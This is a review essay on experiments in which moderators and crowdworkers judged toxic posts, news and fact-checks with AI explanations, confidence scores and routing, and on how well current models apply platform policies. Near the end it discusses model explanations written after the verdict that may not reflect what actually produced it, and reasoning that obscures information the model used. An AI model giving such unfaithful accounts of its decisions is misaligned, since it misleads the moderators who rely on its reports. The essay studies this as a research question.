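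A survey after the experiment suggests why policy labels had no effect. Only 8% of the moderators consistently took them into account, while 80% looked at them when in doubt and 12% ignored them. Moderators who already know a policy have little reason to read it again. None of the 25 moderators was a new hire, so the result may not hold for trainees, or for experienced moderators in the week after a policy changes.

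The moderators used tagged spans much more. In the survey, 60% said they used them consistently and 32% when in doubt, and 84% preferred them to policy labels. Every display in *BIASX* slowed participants down, but a tag adds hardly any text to read. The experiment with the moderators had no display with plain highlights, so they may have saved time because the tags named the role of each phrase or just because the relevant words stood out.

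### Moderators who saw the tags first

Of the nine moderators who saw the tagged spans first, two were faster with them and three were slower. Of the other 16, seven were faster and none were slower. The researchers coded each moderator's result as −1 for slower, 0 for no change and 1 for faster, and found a correlation of .66 between this number and the round in which the tags appeared.

This probably happened because the moderators needed time to get used to the posts. Nearly half (48%) said the posts differed from their usual work in slang, abbreviations or topic. Moderators who started with tagged spans were still adjusting while they used them, which made the tags seem slow, whereas those who started with the post alone had adjusted by the time the tags appeared, which made the tags seem fast.

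The individual results therefore don't reliably show how many moderators benefit from tags. The average is more trustworthy, because the rotation spread the adjustment period almost evenly over the three displays. The extra moderator who started with tagged spans would, if anything, have made the saving look slightly smaller. The model had no term for the round, though, which would have separated the effect of the display from that of getting used to the posts. For policy labels, the correlation was weaker (.41), and the moderators who became slower had seen the labels either first or last.

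### Accuracy with correct and wrong explanations

Neither display changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts with misleading explanations. Moderators made about 2,000 decisions on such posts with each display (25 moderators with 80 posts each), so a shift as large as the 15.6 points that *BIASX* reported for one post would have been easy to see. Professionals may be harder to mislead than crowdworkers. The moderators noticed some of the false tags and criticised them in the survey. They also said they sometimes had to read the whole post anyway to understand the tagged words.

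The experiment tested only one kind of misleading advice, though. Every explanation supported the verdict "violation", so no moderator saw a toxic post with an explanation for why it was supposedly harmless. That kind of error misled participants on the post in *BIASX*.

The overall accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Since 90% of the posts were violations, a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the best moderator scored 92.13% and the worst 73.13%. Mistakes on harmless posts can account for at most 10 points of the worst moderator's errors, so this moderator must have passed at least about 17% of all the posts when the answer key counted them as violations. An experienced professional who disagrees with the key this often may be applying Snapchat's rules correctly, even though the researchers had tried to adapt the key to those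 rules, for example by relabelling threats against people outside the protected groups as violations.

The posts were also mostly explicit. Vidgen and colleagues had a category for subtle or implicit abuse, "animosity", which made up 23% of the hateful posts whose type they recorded. PLEAD has no category for subtle abuse, only for dehumanisation, threats, derogation and support for hate crimes. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether tags would help with comments like the one about the box.

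The moderators told the researchers that slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context usually made them unsure. A tag marks an unfamiliar word without explaining it. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations to the tags for complex posts. They expect this to improve accuracy but not speed.

### Tags produced by a model

A platform would have to generate its tags with software, which makes errors. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested such tags on a dataset that includes implicit hate. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to tag a large set of posts, then trained smaller models on the results to tag new posts. One display marked the intent of a passage, such as derogation, threat or general hostility. Another marked mentions of social groups. A third showed the probability that a post was hate speech, according to a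 classifier built on HateBERT, a 2021 language model.

Five senior moderators selected the test posts, and the researchers kept those that at least four agreed on. They then recruited 100 people through the crowdsourcing service Clickworker, and each person judged about 63 posts. Although the paper's ethics statement calls these people professional moderators, the recruitment details mention language, age and gender but not moderation experience, so it is safer to treat them as crowdworkers.

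As controls, the researchers also showed random probabilities and highlighted random words.

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness of highlights (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.04 | |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.33 | 3.81 |
| Random words in place of intent tags | 66% | 38.28 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.12 | 3.46 |
| Random words in place of group tags | 64% | 39.52 | 2.54 |
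| Classifier's probability | 71% | 31.78 | |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.67 | |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, well beyond the roughly 4 points that chance could produce if each display received an equal share of the decisions (about 900). With the other displays, accuracy stayed within 4 points of what moderators achieved without help. Knowing which group a post mentions did not help much, which *BIASX* also found.

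An intent tag suggests a verdict, because a passage marked "threat" is probably hateful. The classifier was right on 70% of the posts, and participants with intent tags scored 79%, which suggests that they added their own judgement instead of just copying it. But the tags may have pointed to the right verdict more often than the classifier did, and the paper doesn't report how often they did. Carvallo and colleagues describe people with intent tags as outperforming the machine by 12.9%, which is the 9-point difference as a share of 70%. Because the classifier was small, this doesn't show that people with tags would beat a current language model.

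Along with this gain, participants took 6.3 seconds (23%) longer with intent tags than without help. Some of the extra time may have gone into rating the tags, which people who saw only the post did not have to do. Random highlights added even more time, 11 to 12 seconds, but lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 3 points. Participants apparently tried to make sense of the meaningless marks without being misled much.

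The moderators could not tell the classifier's real probabilities from random ones, rating them 3.08 and 3.12 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had calibrated the real probabilities, so poor calibration is an unlikely explanation. If each moderator saw all seven displays, they saw only about nine posts with each, which gave them little chance to learn how reliable the probabilities were.

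Tags made professionals faster without changing their accuracy, but made crowdworkers more accurate and slower. Experience may explain the difference, since people who are still learning what counts as hate speech have more to gain from seeing the relevant category. The posts may also have contributed, because the dataset in the later experiment contains more implied hate, and accuracy on it without help was 67%, which left plenty of room to improve.

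### Highlighted keywords in a live queue at Google

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested a model's explanations with working moderators in a real review queue. The queue contained user reports in English that could fall under more than 20 of Google's policies. PaLM 2, Google's language model from 2023, checked each post and returned a verdict with keywords to explain it, which the review screen highlighted. Moderators who had volunteered used the feature for two weeks, and the researchers compared their decisions with their own decisions from the previous two weeks.

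With highlights, moderators' recall (the share of violations they caught) rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, according to Google's quality checks. Review time did not change significantly. Highlights had not made crowdworkers more accurate in the Wikipedia experiment, but a moderator with more than 20 policies to consider can use a highlighted word to find the relevant rule. PaLM 2 was also more capable than the 2018 model.

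It is hard to attribute the whole gain to the highlights because no group worked without them in the second fortnight. A change in the mix of reports or more practice with the policies could have contributed. Volunteers may also take more care while testing a new tool.

Thomas and colleagues report a sample of more than 500 posts in each period, but about 90% of the reports in this queue concern posts that break no rule. If the sample had the same mix, 500 posts would include about 50 violations, and a 9-point difference in recall would amount to four or five posts. A difference that small would not produce the reported significance (p < .001), so the sample must have contained many more violations, or the calculation must have treated the data differently.

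In the Snapchat experiment, an unusually high 90% of posts were violations, compared with about 10% in Google's queue. A display that led moderators to see violations where there were none would do far more damage in a queue like Google's, where most posts are harmless, than the Snapchat study could show.

### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

Unpaid volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, and their tools can have a different aim, such as making decisions more consistent. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) predicts how each member of a moderation team would vote on a comment and shows the predictions in a chart. When the team is likely to split, it recommends a vote by several moderators. In a simulation that used crowdworkers' labels for a rule of the debate forum r/ChangeMyView, sending 60% of the comments to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them.

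Six moderators, all from other communities, then used the system for about 20 minutes each, applying the same rule to real comments and thinking aloud. The model that made the predictions was trained on past decisions by the forum's own moderators and was right on 75% of the test comments. Five of the six said the predictions influenced whether they called for a panel, usually because a prediction differed from their own judgment. Three felt the predictions did not sway their view on removing a comment, and two tried to decide before looking at them.

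These are the moderators' own accounts, and the researchers did not measure how the predictions affected their speed or accuracy. Still, they resemble the survey at Snapchat, where most moderators turned to policy labels only when in doubt. Three of the Reddit moderators said that they would not look at the prediction when they were confident. One of the six said that when they felt unsure and the model seemed certain, they would skip the panel and "probably just go with what the model predicts". A wrong prediction would then have the most influence on the comments that the moderator finds hardest to judge.

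## Confidence scores and explanations in fact-checking

The most detailed test of displayed confidence scores comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to fact-check sentences written by an AI model. Nobody in the study judged toxicity, so its results apply to moderation only by analogy. They are still useful because the researchers varied the software's verdict, confidence score, reasoning and evidence separately. Accuracy was highest when the software decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest. On the cases left to people, quoted evidence helped participants at first, but not once they had more practice. Showing a verdict with a confidence score or with reasoning led participants to follow wrong advice.

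### The sentences and the assistant

The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae". Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged whether each of the 1,918 sentences was accurate, and the majority judgment became the answer key. This key is less open to dispute than one for subtle toxicity, because anyone can look up factual claims, such as whether phosphorus feeds algae.

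The researchers recruited participants from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and selected them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Participants worked in one-hour sessions and could search the web themselves.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web and quoted evidence word for word. It then generated a short explanation and a verdict for each claim. Finally, it gave a verdict on the whole sentence, rating it accurate only if every claim was accurate.

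The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the assistant's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. The score could not fall below 50%, because there were only two possible verdicts. It was fairly well calibrated. Participants saw it as a band with a rounded number, such as "low (65%)", and the researchers told them they could read the number as the likelihood that the verdict was right.

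### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first experiment, participants rated all 1,918 sentences without help, and each sentence received about five ratings. Jain and colleagues then tried confidence-based routing. They accepted the assistant's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and used the participants' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
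|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of participants | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Assistant if confident, otherwise participants | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Routing raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with the assistant alone, a small but statistically significant gain. It was small because people decided only 15% of the sentences. On those, they were 10.8 points more accurate than the assistant:

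280 / 1,918 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences

A reviewer who made no mistakes on the 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy to about 93.5%.

Routing uncertain sentences to people worked because the confidence score identified many of the assistant's mistakes and because people did not make all the same ones. The assistant was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept. Participants' accuracy also fell on the uncertain sentences, but much less than the assistant's.

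The paper gives a figure of 80.6% for the participants' majority verdict on all sentences, but an appendix gives 84.7%. The assistant alone did better than both figures. The combined figure of 89.3% may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. Other thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the assistant alone, so the gain does not depend on using exactly 62%.

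### Ten ways to show the assistant's work

In the second experiment, Jain and colleagues tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences routed to them. They divided participants into ten groups, one of which worked without the assistant. The other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. All groups rated sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or lower, and the main analysis covers the same 280 sentences as before.

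The table shows the average accuracy of individual participants. "No clear change" means the result did not differ significantly from that of participants who worked alone.

| Display | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
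| Evidence and reasoning | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower | no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | lower | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | lower | no clear change |
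| Two opposed fact-checks | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

One caption in the paper gives unaided participants' accuracy as 69.3%, but the separate results for right and wrong verdicts are consistent only with 67.3%.

Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that raised average accuracy significantly. Participants who saw them did 8 points better than unaided participants when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it. The display also showed no verdict, so participants had to reach their own conclusions. Search results without selected quotations did not help, though participants spent more time per sentence with them than with any other display.

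The 6-point gain makes the evidence for this benefit look stronger than it is. The researchers compared nine displays with unaided work, and the p-value for quoted evidence was .023. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. Quoted evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays, and clearly beat only the verdict with confidence and the two opposed fact-checks.

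All nine displays slowed participants down, and adding the confidence score seemed to slow them further. The experiment therefore offers little support for platforms using any of the displays to speed up decisions.

### Following the assistant when it is wrong

Showing the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy the most when the verdict was right, from 71.3% to 86%. Average accuracy with this display was only 69.8%, which implies that participants were right on about 45% of the sentences where the verdict was wrong. Participants who worked alone were right on 61.5% of those sentences. The gain and the loss were each about 15 points, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

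Whether such a display is worthwhile depends on *r*, the share of the assistant's verdicts that are right. Using the figures above,

accuracy with quoted evidence = 79.3 × *r* + 64 × (1 − *r*)

accuracy with evidence, reasoning and verdict = 86 × *r* + 45 × (1 − *r*)

The display with the verdict does better once *r* exceeds about 74%, but above about 76%, the assistant alone is more accurate than a participant who sees that display. If people reacted the same way at every level of accuracy, showing them the full fact-check would almost never be the best choice. A platform would do better to show evidence on uncertain cases and accept the assistant's verdict on the others.

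Showing participants two opposed fact-checks, one arguing for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did not cause over-reliance, but it also did not help them when the assistant was right. They may have ignored both fact-checks because this display had twice as much text as any other. Two-sided explanations of tweets had a similar result, and there too it was unclear whether people weighed the arguments or skipped them. As with the tweets, the assistant had not been trained to argue for both sides, so better arguments might have helped more.

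Paying participants a bonus for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. The researchers repeated three of the conditions, offering an extra hour's pay to participants who got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. Participants who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate on these sentences than unaided participants offered the same bonus. Earlier research on other tasks had found that bonuses reduced over-reliance, so the effect of a bonus probably depends on how hard it is to check the advice.

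The wording of the fact-checks may have added to the problem. The researchers had trained a separate model on people's preferences between fact-checks, and they used it to choose the highest-scoring fact-check from the runs that supported the majority verdict. Participants therefore saw a fact-check that people would probably like, even when its conclusion was wrong.

### A low score as a warning

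In the second experiment, participants who saw a low confidence score beside the verdict did worse than unaided participants when the verdict was wrong. The estimated effect was −0.356 on the statistical model's log-odds scale, or a fall of roughly 9 percentage points. Confidence scores were 75% or lower for every sentence in the experiment, and 62% or lower for the 280 sentences in the main analysis. In theory, low confidence should lead a moderator to examine a case more carefully.

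The evidence that the confidence score caused this fall is weaker. Participants who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse when the verdict was wrong, and Jain and colleagues conclude that a verdict misleads people when it comes with another piece of information. However, at least one display without significant over-reliance had an estimated effect of almost the same size (−0.343). The result for the verdict with confidence was only narrowly significant (p = .042), and the researchers did not test whether adding the score to the verdict made a difference.

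People shown the evidence and reasoning agreed with the assistant slightly less when they also saw the confidence score. Their accuracy fell from 86% to 84% when the verdict was right, and wrong verdicts did somewhat less harm. These differences may be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a low score protects people from bad advice, but little reason to think that the score itself makes them more gullible.

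People's own rules for using confidence scores may explain part of this. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, a 2024 paper on confidence in language models, one participant reported becoming very sceptical when confidence was below 50%. That rule would never have applied to the fact-checking assistant, whose score started at 50%. Another participant "relied on the AI regardless" when they had no idea of the answer. Following advice that is 60% likely to be right is reasonable for someone who would otherwise guess. But participants who worked alone in the fact-checking experiment did better than 60%, and people who don't know how accurate they are unaided cannot tell whether the advice is better than their own judgement.

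Experiments in other fields also give mixed results. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that users of a breast-cancer decision aid trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer when it showed low confidence. High confidence raised trust slightly but lowered performance by a small but significant amount. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, reports that displayed confidence helped people agree with the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Written explanations brought no significant improvement in the same experiment.

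People can also learn how reliable a confidence score is. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with AI systems whose confidence was too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. They improved with experience in all conditions. Moderators could learn in the same way only if they regularly found out which of the software's verdicts had been wrong, but a moderator who approves a post may never hear about it again. An update could also change what a score means and mislead moderators who had learned to interpret it.

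### What happened with more practised participants

The second experiment had too few ratings per sentence for a reliable majority verdict, so Jain and colleagues repeated the condition with quoted evidence and opened it to all previous participants. Individual participants were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority verdict was right on 84.5%. When the assistant decided the other sentences, combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided participants had decided the uncertain ones.

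The whole 2-point difference cannot be attributed to the quoted evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first experiment, when participants had less practice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. Each sentence also received more ratings when evidence was shown (an average of 6.4, compared with 5.3 without it), and more ratings tend to make a majority verdict more accurate.

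A later wave allowed a fairer comparison because the researchers collected new unaided ratings at the same time. Unaided participants were now right 74.1% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second experiment. This was nearly as accurate as participants had been with quoted evidence. The next table gives the accuracy over all sentences when the assistant decided the confident cases and the majority of each group decided the uncertain ones.

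| What participants saw in the later wave | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The full display, which included confidence, significantly lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display without confidence had no significant effect, but the researchers report no direct comparison of the two, so the confidence score may not have caused the drop.

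The most obvious reason the evidence stopped helping is that, with practice, people learn to search well and recognise a reliable source, so they have less use for somebody else's quotations. The earlier benefit may also have been partly due to chance. Either way, an average gain among new participants is a poor guide to what experienced moderators would gain. The professionals at Snapchat did not become more accurate with explanations either.

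The later wave also used a different set of sentences, which could explain why the full display did harm. The second experiment included only sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or lower. Participants in the later wave rated all 1,918 sentences, so most of the verdicts they saw were right. They may have come to trust the assistant on the easy sentences and then followed it on the uncertain ones. A platform that routes cases by confidence would normally send its moderators only the uncertain ones, which is closer to the second experiment. If moderators also check a sample of the software's confident decisions, their situation is more like the later wave.

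Routing itself remained useful throughout. Even with practice, unaided participants were less accurate than the assistant over the whole set (85.8% by majority verdict, versus 87.7%). Combining the two was better than using either alone.

### Free-text explanations and blind trust in news

Jain and colleagues showed participants explanations generated by the assistant, including their mistakes. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) used explanations written by people to test what a very good system might offer. In that study, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged how truthful eight news articles were.

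The AI system was simulated, and the researchers set the truthfulness rating it showed, from 0% to 100%. One group saw only this rating and basic details such as the source. Another also saw highlighted claims, emotional language and a readability score, and a third saw a free-text explanation beside the rating. The researchers deliberately gave two of the eight articles the wrong rating, presenting one true article as fake and one fake article as true, so the system was right on 75% of the articles.

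Participants rated each article before and after they saw the system's output, so the ratings show directly whether the advice changed a person's mind. Most of the moderation experiments had to compare different groups of people instead.

| Participants | Before seeing the system's output | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers' final judgements were more accurate than both their first judgements and the system's ratings. It probably helped that the researchers used clearly true or clearly fake articles for the two wrong ratings, so that participants had a good chance of noticing the errors. The journalists barely improved because they were already more accurate than the system.

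Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free-text explanations helped non-experts in particular. They base this on the finding that crowdworkers were significantly less accurate than journalists when both groups saw highlights, but not when both saw free-text explanations. However, the difference was also not significant when both saw only the rating (p = .06), and only eight to ten journalists used each version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The paper reports no direct test of whether crowdworkers were more accurate with free-text explanations than with the rating alone, so the 9-point gain is evidence for the rating and its accompanying information as a whole.

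To measure how far people followed the system, the researchers calculated what share of the distance to its rating each person moved:

movement = (second rating − first rating) / (system's rating − first rating)

The result was limited to values between 0 and 1. A participant who first rated an article 80% true, then changed their answer to 50% after seeing a system rating of 20%, would have moved half the distance to the system's rating and scored 0.5.

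After seeing the system's output, both crowdworkers and journalists became less accurate on the two articles it mislabelled. They moved less towards its wrong ratings than towards its right ones, so they did not always follow it blindly. Crowdworkers followed the wrong ratings more than journalists did. Journalists who rated their own information skills highly lost less accuracy on these articles, but the 27 journalists were split into three skill levels, so each level had very few people.

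Schmitt and colleagues also state that the free-text version led to blind trust. Their tests compare kinds of articles and kinds of participants rather than the three versions of the system, so they cannot show that an explanation made a wrong rating more persuasive than it would have been alone. Crowdworkers who saw highlights or free text did report trusting the system more and finding it more useful than those who saw only the rating. Participants in *BIASX* likewise found GPT-3.5's explanations helpful but did not become more accurate overall.

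### From facts to toxic posts

Platforms already divide moderation work in much this way, and Thomas and colleagues want language models to settle the clear cases and help people with the rest. *ToxicChat* (2023) used a version of this approach to label conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers compared software scores with people's labels on 720 examples, then chose a threshold at which they expected an error rate of at most 1%. Using Perspective's scores left 40% of the data for people to label, while OpenAI's moderation service would have left 60%, so the labelling work saved depended heavily on the software.

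*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested routing on toxic comments, choosing what a moderator should review either by the model's uncertainty or by its toxicity score. The moderator was simulated, and its verdicts were counted as correct. Such a test measures how well a score finds the model's mistakes, but it overstates how much real people would add. On the fact-checking sentences, a perfect reviewer would have gained nearly 6 points, while the unaided participants in the first experiment gained 1.6.

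Confidence scores still vary in quality between newer models. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that confidence scores from one model, Jev, were useful for deciding which cases to leave to people, both when choosing the relevant policy and when detecting harmful content. Scores from another model, Laya, were less reliable for this. On one hate speech test, Laya's scores did well on a measure of how close probabilities are to outcomes but were poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

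Routing could also work less well for subtle toxicity than it did for facts, because a model may misread an implied insult in every run and a moderator may miss it for the same reason. Fact-checkers can search for a source that neither they nor the model knew at first, but often no source can settle what a remark implies.

No published experiment appears to have shown reviewers of toxic posts the same verdict with and without a confidence score. The hate speech study by Carvallo and colleagues came close, comparing a classifier's probability with a random one and with no help. But the probability was itself the advice, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the verdict from that of the confidence. Lai and colleagues, who studied toxic comments, varied the explanations and measured participants' own confidence, not their reactions to the model's confidence.

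The finding of over-reliance is the most likely to apply to moderation, because wrong explanations also misled people in the experiments on hateful tweets and, for at least one post, in *BIASX*. The benefit of quoted evidence is harder to reproduce there. For a post, the nearest equivalent would be material that a moderator can check without accepting the software's verdict, such as the surrounding conversation or a documented meaning of a slang term. For the comment about the box, that could be the video of the woman moving house, which would show whom the stranger was addressing. The moderator would still have to decide whether the remark is a stereotype that the policy forbids.

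## How good the explanations of current models are

In *BIASX*, GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for six of the ten difficult toxic posts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that newer, much stronger models often reach the right verdict when they receive a platform's written policy, but there is far less evidence about the reasons they give. Researchers have counted which rules the models cite and compared one model's reasons with another's, but none of the studies below reports a percentage of correct reasons to compare with the 60% in *BIASX*.

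### Giving a model the policy

In policy-as-prompt moderation, a general language model receives a platform's written rules in its prompt, much as gpt-oss-safeguard does. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested this approach on Bluesky posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026).

The policy in the prompt has up to three parts. The first defines labels such as "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" (242 words), the second contains Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), and the third explains what each label covers and exempts (1,198 words). The post's text and any images follow the policy. The model returns the label that fits best, or "no moderation", and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

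After the model gave its verdict, the researchers sent a second message asking it to explain the decision in two or three sentences, naming first the part of the post that triggered it and then the rule. They also asked for exact quotations from the policy, even when the model had judged the post harmless. For the complaint about the rain, a good answer would be "no moderation", with the explanation that the swearing is aimed at the weather. The model could quote the exemption for crude language that "is not directed as an attack against a specific person or group".

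### Verdicts on Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 posts in four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The table shows the precision (share of flags that were right) and recall (share of violations caught) of four models given the full policy, on the random posts and the unlabelled lookalikes.

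| Verdicts from | Random: precision | Random: recall | Lookalikes: precision | Lookalikes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 67% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 42% | 67% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 44% | 62% | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31% | 58% | 72% | 86% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | none flagged | 0% |

Bluesky scored zero on the lookalikes because the researchers chose posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled. The comparison is fair on random posts, where all four models caught far more violations than Bluesky's mix of software and moderators. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so a single violation changes recall by about 4 percentage points.

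Gemini flagged roughly 30 of the random posts, and nearly half of those were harmless. If a platform showed moderators a reason for each flag, nearly half of the reasons would be for flagging harmless posts.

The lookalikes are closer to a review queue, since about 35% of them broke the rules. Gemini's precision and recall there imply that it caught about 300 of the 346 violations, missed about 45 and flagged about 75 harmless posts, so about 88% of its verdicts were correct. That is also the upper limit on the share of its explanations that are right, because an explanation that supports a wrong verdict can't be right. The true share is probably lower, because a model can flag the right post under the wrong rule, or name the right rule and misread the post.

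This 88% is not comparable with GPT-3.5's 60%, which comes from demeaning texts that a classifier had misjudged. Six of the nine labels in the Bluesky study concern nudity, sexual content, gore or self-harm, and many of those posts are images that a model can classify without interpreting any implied meaning.

### Rules or examples

When given only label definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 25%.

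Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the guidelines and detailed rules with examples, giving the model ten earlier posts for each label. The best version used the most typical posts. Gemini did about as well with these as with the written policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60), but labelling cost 2.7 times as much. Gemma 4 caught 92% of violations on random posts, but only 31% of the posts it flagged were violations.

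Choosing the examples that most resembled the post under review worked worse than choosing typical ones. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts that were flagged rose from 13.6% to 28.7%, and "rude" was the label most often given wrongly. The researchers suspect that the models matched wording or images instead of meaning.

Including examples in the prompt also limits the reasons a model can give. To save space, the researchers left the detailed rules out of these prompts, so the model had only one-sentence label definitions to quote. A platform could show the moderator a similar past case instead, but the study did not test whether that would help.

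### Implied insults, dialects and other languages

Models built for safety checks do not necessarily give better verdicts than general models. Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for detecting unsafe prompts and answers, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts under its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44.

In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) tested earlier safety models on text from ten datasets labelled by people. OpenAI's moderation model had an average F1 of 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. Such models averaged 0.92 on a test set of machine-written hate speech, so synthetic tests can overstate their performance on real posts. The researchers' own model, SafePhi, scored 0.89 on the human-labelled text, but it had the advantage of training on other posts from the same datasets.

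One of their examples is close to the comment about the box. In it, the writer reports having just seen a woman park "masterfully", which is "a first for me". Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma passed it as safe, while OpenAI's model and SafePhi flagged it. Machlovi and colleagues conclude that language models struggle with implicit hate. But some of the errors may be in the labels, because their answer key also marks a remark about eating yellow snow in childhood as unsafe. The test covered only verdicts and categories, so it doesn't show whether a model that flagged the parking remark could have explained why.

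The evidence for languages other than English is thinner still, and GPT-5's results on Persian tweets were mixed. Majumdar and colleagues did not examine whether the models make more errors on posts written by or aimed at particular groups, so their results can't show how the models treat dialects. A model that mistakes a friendly word in a dialect for an insult could still quote a real rule against insults, and a moderator who doesn't know the dialect would have little reason to doubt the explanation.

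### What a quoted rule lets a moderator check

When a model quotes the policy in its explanation, software can confirm that the words appear there, which rules out an invented rule. The moderator can then check whether the rule fits the post and whether an exemption applies. If a model labelled the complaint about the rain "rude" and quoted the ban on "crude language", a moderator who opened the policy would find the exemption for swearing at a situation a few lines further on.

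Quotations help less with subtle posts. For "It's too heavy for you", the closest passages in the Bluesky prompt concern discrimination against protected groups and attacks based on characteristics such as sex, and neither mentions stereotypes. The moderator can see the rule but still has to decide whether a condescending remark counts as discrimination.

People can disagree about the reasons for a label as well as the label itself. Two of the study's researchers compared Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on posts that the models had labelled differently. They judged which label was better and, separately, how well each model had used the policy to support its own label. Their chance-corrected agreement on the second question was only 0.25. For example, one post was an obscene insult involving Christ, which Gemma treated as intolerance towards Christians and Qwen as crude language. One researcher accepted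 both labels and both justifications, while the other preferred Gemma's.

A single figure for the quality of explanations is hard to produce. *BIASX* could count an explanation as wrong when it missed an implication that the researchers had agreed on. But where several rules could apply, a reason can be sound even if another reader would give a different one.

On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, 40% of the 177 rules were cited by neither Gemma nor Qwen. This may be because the guidelines also cover matters that few of these posts involved, such as copyright and ban evasion. The two models cited similar rules when they chose the same label and different rules when they chose different labels. This pattern would be expected whether the models used the rules to reach their verdicts or found rules to fit the verdicts afterwards.

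### Reasons that come after the verdict

The model generates its reason after the verdict, as GPT-3.5 did in *BIASX*, so the reason will normally support the verdict, whatever led the model to it. GPT-3 could defend either verdict on the same tweet. The Bluesky study also instructed its models to leave out any alternatives they had considered. A close decision can therefore come with a reason that sounds certain.

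An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. A correct explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a model might flag a post because it contains the word "Muslim", then accurately explain the insult in the post. The moderator would make the right decision with that explanation, but the model would go on to flag harmless posts that contain the same word.

Having the model reason before it decides doesn't guarantee that its explanation is faithful. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) cites several studies in which the written reasoning obscured information that the model had used.

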